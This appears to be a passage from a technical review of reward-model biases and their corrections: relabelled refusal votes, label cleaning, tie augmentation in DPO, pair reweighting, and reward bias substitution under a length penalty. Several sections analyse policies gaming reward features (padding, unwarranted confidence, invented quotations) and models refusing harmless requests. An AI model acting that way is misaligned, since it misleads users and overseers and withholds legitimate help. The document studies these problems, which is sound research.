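Deleting a pair removes a vote, while relabelling it also adds a vote for the other side. Suppose the refusal won only 50 of the 1,000 pairs. The table shows what a reward model would learn from these pairs under each treatment.

| Treatment | Pairs left | Refusal's win rate | Refusal's reward lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5% | −2.94 |
| Delete all the pairs | 0 | – | Depends on other data |
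| Delete unsafe wins until even | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| Swap 450 unsafe wins | 1,000 | 50% | 0 |
| Swap every pair | 1,000 | 95% | +2.94 |

Swapping every pair teaches the opposite preference as strongly as the voters expressed the original one. It also reverses the 50 votes for the refusal, which a developer who wanted to reward refusals should keep.

Deleting the 1,000 strongest examples might not have been enough, because the refusal feature appears in 16% of Arena pairs and a reward model could still learn from the remaining ones to score refusals lower. Movva and colleagues don't report a test of deletion, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from adding the new labels and how much from removing the old ones.

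Relabelled data also no longer show what people chose. A researcher who later used the data to study Arena's users would conclude that they like refusals. A developer can avoid this by keeping the original votes and storing the new labels separately.

### Informative about users, unwanted by the developer

These votes aren't spurious by the invariance test, because replacing a refusal with an answer changes people's choices. They don't look like an unthinking habit either. Someone who asks for explicit fiction and votes for a response that provides it would probably stand by that choice on reflection, though it's less certain that someone who votes for flattery would.

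The developer's reasons for overruling voters have to come from outside the preference data. As with flattery, an answer that satisfies the user may affect other people. Someone who asks how to poison a neighbour can judge whether the instructions are clear, but shouldn't decide whether a model gives them out. A developer may also have legal duties that voters don't share. Votes against refusals are therefore informative about users, and they are spurious only if the developer defines them that way. Movva and colleagues call such annotations "misaligned", which fairly describes how they relate to a developer's policy but doesn't mean that the voters made a mistake.

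The main argument against overruling annotators is that developers can be too cautious. Votes against refusals are some of the best evidence that a model refuses harmless requests, and a developer who swaps all of them destroys that evidence. Swapping only the votes on harmful requests is safer. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on users' reactions in real conversations, and uses a language model to separate justified refusals from unjustified ones by checking whether the request was harmful. Its instructions list sexual content in general as harmful or sensitive, so a developer who followed them would overrule more votes than one who objected only to help with violence.

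People may also object to how a model refuses. In the user study from *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. The way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the response, while the user's intent explained almost none. Swapping labels teaches a reward model that a refusal is better than an unsafe answer, but not which refusal is better. To teach that, a developer needs comparisons between different refusals of the same request.

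### Other annotators prefer refusals

Annotators in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, preferred responses that deflected unethical requests. The table shows how this preference varies across four of the data sets that Movva and colleagues analysed.

| Data set | Feature of the response | Effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31% |
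| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | +10% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34% |

HH-RLHF's annotators disliked evasion in general. Responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering directly also lost 14% in win rate. On controversial topics, PRISM's annotators also disliked responses that declined to express any opinion, but they disliked definite opinions too and favoured a neutral discussion.

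Other preferences also reverse between data sets. The researchers had a language model check 10,000 pairs from each data set for the same features. Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's annotators disliked it more than any other feature tested. Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences, but Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured them.

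Much of this probably comes down to who labelled the data and why. Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own requests, whereas Anthropic used paid crowd workers, some of whom were trying to get harmful answers out of a model. A person may reasonably want different things in these two roles.

Developers often mix such data sets. Suppose a developer combines equal numbers of Arena pairs, in which the refusal wins 35% of the time, and HH-RLHF pairs, in which it wins 57%. The refusal then wins 46% of the time overall, so a reward model that couldn't distinguish the two kinds of prompt would slightly prefer compliance everywhere, a preference that neither group of annotators expressed. Finding the conflict before training at least lets the developer choose which group to follow on which prompts.

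### Cleaning by label quality

A developer can also look for labels that seem wrong, instead of naming an unwanted preference. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of doing this on four data sets. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned version and scored the resulting models' answers with a separate reward model. The table shows average scores for some of the methods. Scores in different columns aren't comparable.

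| Training data | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Committee majority disagrees: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority disagrees: swap | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

The committee consists of six public reward models. Removing a pair when more than half of them ranked its two responses opposite to the label gave the highest score on all four data sets. Data cleaned this way also beat uncleaned data in 26 of 28 comparisons with seven other training algorithms, and in 11 of 16 with four other base models.

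Five of the detection methods came in two versions, one that removed suspect pairs and one that swapped their labels. Removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the committee had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. If both answers are generic or invented, swapping the labels doesn't help. Some of the flagged labels were correct, so swapping them introduced errors.

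This is consistent with the success of relabelling on Arena. Movva and colleagues selected pairs for a known reason and knew which response they wanted to win. A committee's disagreement with a label comes without a reason, so it is much weaker grounds for reversing the label.

Yeh and Li's other measure is harder to interpret. They had GPT-4o compare each policy trained on cleaned data with the one trained on uncleaned data, and they counted ties as wins. If two policies were equally good and tied 30% of the time, each would score 65%. The committee method scored 65% on UltraFeedback, so that result may not reflect any improvement. On the other three data sets it scored between 70.5% and 77%.

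The average scores have a different weakness, because reward models both cleaned the data and graded the results. If the committee and the grader both give higher scores to a feature such as lists, removing the votes of people who don't prefer that feature will look like an improvement. Yeh and Li used a grader that wasn't on the committee and checked GPT-4o's judgments against human ones on 50 examples, but neither step rules out a shared bias.

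Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning can introduce biases or remove minority viewpoints. For example, a committee that favors lists would flag as errors many sincere choices by annotators who prefer paragraphs. Yeh and Li also point out that preference data have no ground truth, which prevents them from measuring how many of the removed labels were wrong.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

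In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of response. A non-attitude is a rating from someone who has no opinion. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot, so it can change with the wording of the question. A measurement artifact results from a confusing task or a careless reading of it.

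One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points differently, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions apply only to ratings already known to be inconsistent. Some of the cases may have a simpler explanation, because PRISM's annotators often rated several models' replies side by side, and the same greeting may have looked better next to a poor reply than next to a good one.

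In PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, according to the paper's abstract. In a simulation described in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

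PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be 11.3% of them. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may include the changes from keeping only the inconsistent annotators. The figure would also match 17 changes if the simulation covered only about 91 prompts, but the appendix doesn't include the total. In either case, the filter removes half of the annotators rather than just a few unreliable ones.

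The abstract also says that filtering shifts average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, but that figure is the gap between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The researchers' measure of inconsistency for this result is also questionable. Instead of using repeated ratings, they grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy, and compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. Suppose five privacy prompts range from harmless to dangerous. An annotator who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may be paying close attention, but will usually look less consistent than one who gives all five an 80.

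Annotators who scored as less consistent also rated prompts as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. Filtering them out therefore makes the data stricter. A developer who filtered them out to improve quality would unintentionally overrule permissive annotators, much as Movva and colleagues deliberately overruled Arena's voters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. They recommend checking consistency more directly by showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items twice.

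### Error, bias and disagreement

All these methods have to deal with three things that can look alike in a data set. Suppose that annotator $a$'s leaning towards one of two responses is

$$u_a = \mu + b + d_a + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is what people want on average, $b$ is a bias they share, $d_a$ is how much this person's wishes differ from the average, and $\varepsilon$ is random error that changes each time the person answers.

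| | Ask the same person again | Ask other people | Effect of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Answer varies | Answers vary | Error cancels out |
| Systematic bias | Same answer | Mostly the same answer | Bias remains |
| Disagreement | Same answer | Answers differ | Minority disappears |

Random error is the least harmful of the three. If a better response should win 80% of the time and annotators accidentally reverse 10% of their labels, it wins 74% of the time. Its reward lead shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but it still scores higher. A shared bias is harder to deal with, because we can't separate it from what people want by repeating the questions.

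The votes against refusals would pass a consistency check, because most voters would probably make the same choice again and other Arena voters would agree with them. A developer therefore could not find a reason to overrule these votes in any statistic computed from them.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors but models subjective disagreement as real ambiguity. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

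Keeping disagreement in the data can also affect safety. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. The raters disagreed in about 85% of cases. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict did. Some of this advantage may come from having more training data, since there were about three times as many ratings as responses. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the models represented minority views better. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and a model can become less toxic without reflecting both groups' judgments.

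## Adding ties instead of removing pairs

Moya and colleagues keep people's votes unchanged and add ties. For example, a developer could add two versions of the same answer about exercise, one in plain sentences and one as a numbered list, and pick the winner by coin flip. The coin flip contains no information about what people want, but training on many such pairs still weakens a model's preference for lists.

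### Where DPO settles

In Moya and colleagues' simplified setting, a policy scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let $\theta$ be the change in the weights since training began. The DPO loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta\phi)$. Each training step moves the weights along $\Delta\phi$, in proportion to $1-\sigma(\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta\phi)$. This factor starts at one half and shrinks as training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's.

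While the score differences stay small, the factor is close to $\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\beta}{4}\,\theta\cdot\Delta\phi$. The average gradient of the loss is then

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu+\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\theta$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of $\Delta\phi$. The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the second moments, which are the average squared difference in each feature and the average product of the differences in each pair of features. Training settles where the gradient is zero:

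$$\Sigma\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

With one core feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, the spurious weight works out as

$$\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s-\Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\,\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

The numerator shows two ways a spurious weight can arise. If winners have more of the spurious feature, $\mu_s$ is positive and raises the weight. If the feature varies with quality, $\Sigma_{cs}$ isn't zero, and the second term contributes even when $\mu_s$ is zero. More data of the same kind doesn't change either average, so it doesn't remove either effect.

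The second route, the leakage described earlier, surprisingly lowers the weight on a feature that tends to accompany quality once training settles. This is why balancing can turn a preference for lists into an aversion to them.

### A worked example

Let $\beta=1$ and $\mu=(0.04,\,0.03)$, so winners have slightly more of both features. Let the average squared difference be 1 for each feature and the average product of the two differences be 0.5.

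| Training data | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 0.067 | 0.027 |
| Balanced, with the spurious average set to zero | 0.107 | −0.053 |
| Original pairs plus ties | 0.078 | 0.004 |
| Core feature only | 0.080 | – |

A model trained on the original pairs gives 2.5 extra units of the spurious feature as much credit as one unit of quality. Balancing overcorrects, so the model penalises the feature, and a response that is one unit better scores lower if it also has more than 2 extra units of the feature. The spurious weight would be zero if the average difference were 0.02, which is how much more of the feature winners would have through quality alone. Real deletion would also change the other averages, but the error is in the same direction as in the newer reward models that gave lower scores to padded solutions.

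The spurious weight does little harm while the pattern holds. In the original data, the winner leads by 0.0035 on average, and the spurious feature contributes 0.0008 of that. If the pattern reverses after training, that contribution becomes negative and the average lead falls by 46%. With ties added, the same reversal lowers the lead by only 8%. Reinforcement learning can change the pattern by itself, for example when a policy learns to pad its answers.

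### When the two routes cancel

Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it vanishes only if the two routes cancel exactly. The routes do cancel in one important case, when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula and care only about the core feature. In the example, the spurious average is then exactly 0.02 and the weight is zero. The same holds beyond this example, because logistic regression recovers the annotators' true weights from enough data when the model includes every feature they used.

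So the invariance assumption and Bradley–Terry choices together produce the coincidence that the theorem excludes. The other 0.01 in the example must come from something else. Annotators may favour the spurious feature out of habit, or the feature may indicate some aspect of quality that the core feature doesn't capture. Moya and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't require Bradley–Terry annotators, and in some of their simulations the annotators' choices depend on the spurious features.

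Training can also stop before the weights settle. The first step moves each weight in proportion to $\mu$, so the weight on a feature that merely accompanies quality rises early and falls later. In one simulation where annotators used only core features, the spurious weights rose, then drifted down, but were still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to score differences too large for their approximation. Language models often train on each pair only once, so a reward model that learns to favour length because longer answers contain more detail could never unlearn it.

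### What a tie changes

If $m$ is the model's lead for one response in a tie, the average loss over the two possible labels is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The average loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the lead is zero. With a lead of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the coin flip agrees with the model and 2.13 if it doesn't, an average of 1.13. Disagreement raises the loss more than agreement lowers it, so training shrinks the lead. The two responses have the same core features, so training can shrink the lead only by changing the model's weights on spurious features.

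In the equation for $\theta_s$, ties add nothing to the averages in the numerator and raise only $\Sigma_{ss}$, in the denominator. The spurious weight therefore moves towards zero without changing sign. The example raises $\Sigma_{ss}$ from 1 to 5, which would take one tie for each ordinary pair if the spurious difference were typically twice as large in ties. By contrast, adding edited pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature always loses lowers $\mu_s$, and adding too many pushes the weight below zero.

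When there are several spurious features, ties that reduce the weight on one can increase the weight on another. Suppose length and lists have equal spurious weights and, after allowing for quality, their differences have a correlation of 0.5 and the second moment for length is 1. Adding ties that vary only length and raise that second moment to 5 cuts the weight on length by 84% but increases the weight on lists by 42%. Moya and colleagues' theorem for several features includes a condition that excludes tie designs that strengthen the overall pull towards spurious features. A developer can reduce the risk by varying many features across the ties.

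### Simulations and hotels

Moya and colleagues first tested linear models with five core and five spurious features. The spurious weights matched the equation when score differences were small. When the differences were larger, the weights matched after a correction for the flattening of the logistic curve. In one test, spurious features varied five times as much in ties as in ordinary pairs. The theory predicts that, in this case, training on a set with 30% ties leaves at most 32% of the original spurious weight, and the measured reductions followed the predicted curve.

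They also trained a small neural network on inputs that mixed core and spurious features, so that it couldn't read either directly. When they reversed the spurious correlation, accuracy was about 25%, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. With ties as a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%, although ties made little difference in small training sets. Much of the network's reliance on spurious features remained, since the gap in accuracy between pairs where those features pointed to the better option and pairs where they pointed to the worse one fell only from about 70 percentage points to 45.

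The researchers invented a hotel recommendation task for a language model. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which of two hotels was better. Other details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, didn't matter but tracked quality almost perfectly in training. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on 5,000 pairs, with ties making up either none or 30% of the training set. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality. In "informative" ties, the two hotels had opposite extremes of the irrelevant details. In the other ties, these details still tracked the small remaining difference in quality.

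| Training | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With other ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The two tie-trained models used the same amount of training data, which was more than the ordinary model used. The 10-point difference between them in the last column is therefore due to the strong contrast in informative ties. When there is no correlation, this contrast adds only one point, and near-equal hotels with random labels provide most of the benefit by themselves. In a separate test that varied the share of ties, making them 10% of the data raised accuracy under a reversed correlation by 11.4 points, half the gain from making them 50%.

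The model trained with informative ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when there was none. A learned dislike of new buildings could explain this, but so could a weak preference for them. In the reversed test, two hotels of similar quality also have similar irrelevant details, so a weak preference for those details rarely changes the choice. In the test with no correlation, the details vary at random and can differ enough between similar hotels for the same preference to make the model choose the worse one.

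### Choosing which ties to add

A tie teaches nothing if the model already scores its two responses equally. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, compare ways of picking the most useful ties from a large pool. Their more precise rule estimates each tie's influence:

$$A_j=\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla E\cdot H^{-1}g_j$$

Here $E$ is the average squared lead that spurious features create, $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss on tie $j$, $H$ is the curvature of the DPO loss around the trained model, and $N$ is the number of ordinary pairs. The estimate can be negative because changing one weight also changes the others.

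The rule that takes less compute needs only the scores of a model trained without ties. It picks the ties with the largest lead, $|m|$, in either direction. If spurious differences in the pool follow a bell curve with the same shape as in the ordinary data, a tie's expected influence is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$. A tie with a lead of 2 should then help about 12 times as much as one with a lead of 0.5.

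The researchers tested both rules on a new version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. For the emoji task, they took pairs of safe and unsafe responses and inserted blue diamonds, usually more in the safe response, which was always the preferred one. To make a tie, they paired a safe response with a copy that had no diamonds. The table shows accuracy for the rule that needs fewer resources.

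| Test | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest leads | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, no correlation | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels, reversed correlation | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis, no correlation | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Emojis, reversed correlation | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

When the correlation was reversed, 300 selected ties on hotels and 500 on emojis worked better than 750 random ones. The more precise rule performed about as well on hotels and slightly worse on emojis. When the correlation stayed the same, using the full pool of ties lowered accuracy on emojis from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the diamonds did predict the winner there.

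Using 300 ties instead of 750 shortens a run of 5,750 pairs by only about 8%, and the developer first has to train a model without ties to score them. Selection would save more work if people had to check every tie by hand. But outside controlled tasks, it could also pick the wrong pairs. A model may strongly favour one response in a supposed tie because that response really is better, and ranking ties by lead puts these mislabelled pairs near the top.

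Developers also can't assume that ties will repair a model they have already trained. When the researchers continued training the model that had learned the spurious pattern, using all 2,000 ties, its accuracy on reversed hotels was 80.2%, compared with 95.3% when they started again from the base model. The continued model's average squared lead between tied hotels rose from 27.4 before it saw any ties to 32.8. For the model trained again from the base, it was 0.5.

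### Deciding that two answers are equal

A developer who builds a tie has to know that the feature it varies doesn't matter. If the developer is wrong, the model learns to ignore something people value. In the worked example, a developer who mistook quality for the spurious feature and added ties that varied it would get a core weight of 0.011 and a spurious weight of 0.055. A feature can also matter on some prompts and not on others. A short and a long answer about the boiling point of ethanol may be equally good, but training on a tie between a short and a long explanation of inflation could lead a model to leave out detail that the reader wanted.

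Moya and colleagues reply that the division into core and spurious features is a tool for analysis, and that developers can use the method without identifying the spurious ones. A developer who knows the spurious feature can edit it directly. A developer who only suspects several features, such as verbosity and formatting, can vary them all while preserving the content. A developer who doesn't suspect any particular feature can build pairs from responses to other prompts. Moya and colleagues also argue that near-ties are sufficient. In a linear simulation where tied responses differed slightly in quality and much more in spurious features, ties still reduced the spurious weights and brought the core weights closer to the values they would have had without spurious features.

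That simulation drew differences in quality and in spurious features independently, so its errors did not systematically favor any feature, whereas people's errors may. If raters treat a list as worth half a unit of quality, they will call two answers equal when the one without a list is half a unit better. Training on these pairs pushes the model to value a list at half a unit too, which is the bias the developer wanted to remove. Ties that raters declare therefore help only if the raters' judgments of equality are better than the judgments behind the original labels. A developer can be fairly confident that a correct calculation is equally good with and without bold text, but much less confident that two replies to someone who has quarrelled with a friend are equally good.

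RRM, which Mao and colleagues and Lu and colleagues used for comparison, adds ties without requiring anyone to name a spurious feature. It takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current one. For example, an answer about exercise and an itinerary for Rome are equally useless to someone asking about tax, regardless of which is longer. Such pairs are easy to make and can differ in many features at once. RRM gives each tie a label halfway between the two outcomes, which has the same average effect on the loss as picking the winner by coin flip.

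Moya, Matlia and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover these pairs, because responses to different prompts usually differ in core features as well. One may be accurate and well written and the other full of errors. The difference hardly matters to the person asking about tax, but a reward model that applies its general preferences to every prompt could become less sensitive to accuracy everywhere. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, RRM raised the larger reward model's overall accuracy but lowered its accuracy on safety, possibly because in some neutral pairs a refusal and a helpful answer are labeled as equal.

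### Reweighting the pairs a developer already has

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweight the existing pairs instead of adding new ones. They give each pair more or less weight depending on how it affects the model's performance on a benchmark. Their benchmark, RM-Bench, contains each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. The correct response has the more elaborate style on easy questions and the less elaborate style on hard ones, so a model that relies on style does well on the easy questions and badly on the hard ones.

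To estimate a pair's effect, the researchers sample many slight variations of a trained reward model. If the variations that fit the pair better also do worse on the hard questions, giving the pair more weight should lower accuracy on those questions. The researchers then calculate the weights that should make the model worse on easy questions and better on hard ones, and retrain it with those weights. One version sets a target for each of three difficulty levels, and another sets a target for each level in each of five subject areas, fifteen in all. The table shows the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on the Skywork collection.

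| Training | Easy | Same style | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the gap between easy and hard questions shrank from 45 points to 17. The model became less dependent on style but no better at judging content, since its accuracy on pairs in the same style fell slightly. Both the targets and the main test came from RM-Bench, so RewardBench 2 is the more independent check. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell in both versions.

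With this method, someone must still decide what is spurious, but the decision is made in the benchmark instead of in each training pair. RM-Bench rewards a model for ignoring style when style conflicts with correctness. It can't show whether a reader prefers a correct answer as a list or as a paragraph, so a developer who reweights data to raise the benchmark score may also weaken preferences that people would endorse.

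The weights make side effects easier to trace. With three targets, accuracy collapsed on safety prompts that the model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the collapse to a small class of training pairs, confirmed this with an ablation, and used the finding to design the version with fifteen targets. Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in the 2-billion- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, and partly reduced it in a Llama model. This suggests that the weights reflect properties of the data as well as quirks of one model.

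## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Wang and colleagues made a reward model less dependent on style, but it became much worse on some safety prompts. Lamparth and colleagues study a related risk they call reward bias substitution, in which a correction weakens one bias but the policy trained with the corrected reward develops another. In their main experiment, the correction is a length penalty.

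### The experiment

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on prompts from a public preference data set. For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses, a Skywork reward model scored them, and the algorithm made responses that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward for a response $y$ with $n(y)$ tokens was

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

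where $r$ is the reward model's score. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each setting, using different random seeds. At $\lambda = 8$, every extra 100 tokens costs 8 points.

They then gave the policies two knowledge tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so a policy only has to name a letter. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the policy had to write its own answer and state the probability that the answer was right. The last row of the table shows how often a policy stated higher confidence in a right TriviaQA answer than in a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

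| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers without lowering MMLU accuracy. But at the strongest setting, TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower than without a penalty, and stated confidence was 4 points higher. The policy's overconfidence, measured as the gap between confidence and accuracy, therefore grew from 24 points to 43. About four fifths of that increase came from the policy getting more answers wrong, and the rest came from its higher confidence.

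Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the change, because the policies trained without a penalty performed about as well as the starting model. But the size of the effect is uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions, sampling error would explain only about 3 points either way, so the four runs probably differed a lot from one another. At $\lambda = 4$, the changes in accuracy and confidence could be due to chance.

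### Why confidence might rise

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy shifted from length to other features that the reward model scores highly. Language models often write more when they are unsure, because they add hedges and qualifications, and reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored the direct version of a wrong answer above one that began with an expression of doubt, even though the doubt was appropriate. A length penalty adds to the incentive to drop the hedge. At $\lambda = 8$, it subtracts 0.8 points for a ten-token hedge, on top of any reduction in the reward model's score.

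The paper describes optimization pressure as moving from one feature to another, but its equations give a slightly different picture. In a simplified version, the reward gives length a weight of $a$ and confidence a weight of $b$, and the two features have a correlation of $\rho$ in the starting model's responses. Training then changes average confidence, measured in standard deviations, by

$$\frac{b + \rho a}{\beta}$$

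If longer answers are less confident, $\rho$ is negative, and the reward for length counteracts the reward for confidence. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $\beta$ are all 1 and $\rho$ is −0.5. Confidence rises by 0.5 with the original reward and by 1 after a developer removes the reward for length, even though the weight on confidence hasn't changed. If the two features were uncorrelated, removing the reward for length would not affect confidence.

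This explanation accounts for the rise in stated confidence better than for the much larger fall in accuracy, since dropping "I think" from an answer doesn't make it wrong. The policy may have stopped recalling relevant facts before answering, or the strong penalty may have damaged it in some other way. MMLU might not reveal such damage, because its answers are single letters.

The policy may also have declined to answer more often, but Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure this. They consider it unlikely, partly because the grader compared answers with the correct ones, but such a grader would presumably mark a refusal as wrong. They also cite a study of the same kind of penalty in three other models, in which the policies became too ready to refuse. They didn't directly test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change, and they used only one reward model, one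 starting model and one set of training prompts.

A policy could also exploit features other than confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit that examined 17 features and found that the same Skywork model rewarded 10 that a language-model judge rated unfavorably, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from officials.

### Five outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward. They check whether average true quality changed and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed.

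| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the result at $\lambda = 8$ as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true quality and treating confidence as spurious. That proxy is narrow, and they didn't report whether people found the shorter answers to ordinary prompts more or less useful.

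Any change in another spurious feature counts as a side effect, even a welcome one. For example, if a length correction improved answers and also reduced flattery, the correction would be a success and the drop in flattery would be a side effect.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature carried useful information. A developer can test for this by training policies with weaker corrections. If one of these policies does better than a policy trained with no correction, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the feature was probably informative.

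### Why a fixed set of responses isn't enough

Benchmarks such as RewardBench test reward models on responses that researchers collected in advance. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a fixed set can always distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection.

The proof uses a simple case. True quality depends only on correctness, but the reward model gives equal weight to length, confidence and correctness. The correction removes length from the reward. The four rows below show how the correction changes the trained policy, in standard deviations, with $\beta = 1$. They differ only in how length is correlated with the other two features in the starting model's responses.

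| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the benchmark are the same in every row, so every benchmark score is the same too. Knowing the true quality of each benchmark response wouldn't help, because the outcomes differ only through the model that training starts from. (The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, so its substitution case involves less of the second spurious feature. Reversing the sign, as here, doesn't affect the argument.)

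Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the reward model still ranks the responses in the same order, but the effect on training is the same as doubling $\beta$. In the earlier example of a reward lead for lists, doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the share of lists from 99.8% to 96%.

According to a second theorem, researchers can identify the outcome by measuring the trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the table classifies outcomes using only the change in true quality and the changes in the other spurious features. In practice, true quality is hard to measure, and an unmeasured feature could still have changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N selection or a short period of reinforcement learning from at least two different starting models, and reporting length, confidence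 and sycophancy alongside accuracy.

Benchmarks can still be useful, since the first theorem shows only that identical scores can accompany different outcomes. In the earlier experiment with ten reward models, benchmark accuracy partly predicted policy quality. The theorem also has an exception when the fixed responses come from the starting model and $\beta$ is known. Researchers can then estimate the outcome by giving each response the weight it would have after training. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes.

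### Two published corrections tested again

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) correct a reward model's scores without retraining it. They fit a smooth curve that predicts a response's score from its length, then subtract the prediction from the score. Calibrating 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor. The method assumes that responses of different lengths are equally good on average, so it treats the whole trend between length and score as bias.

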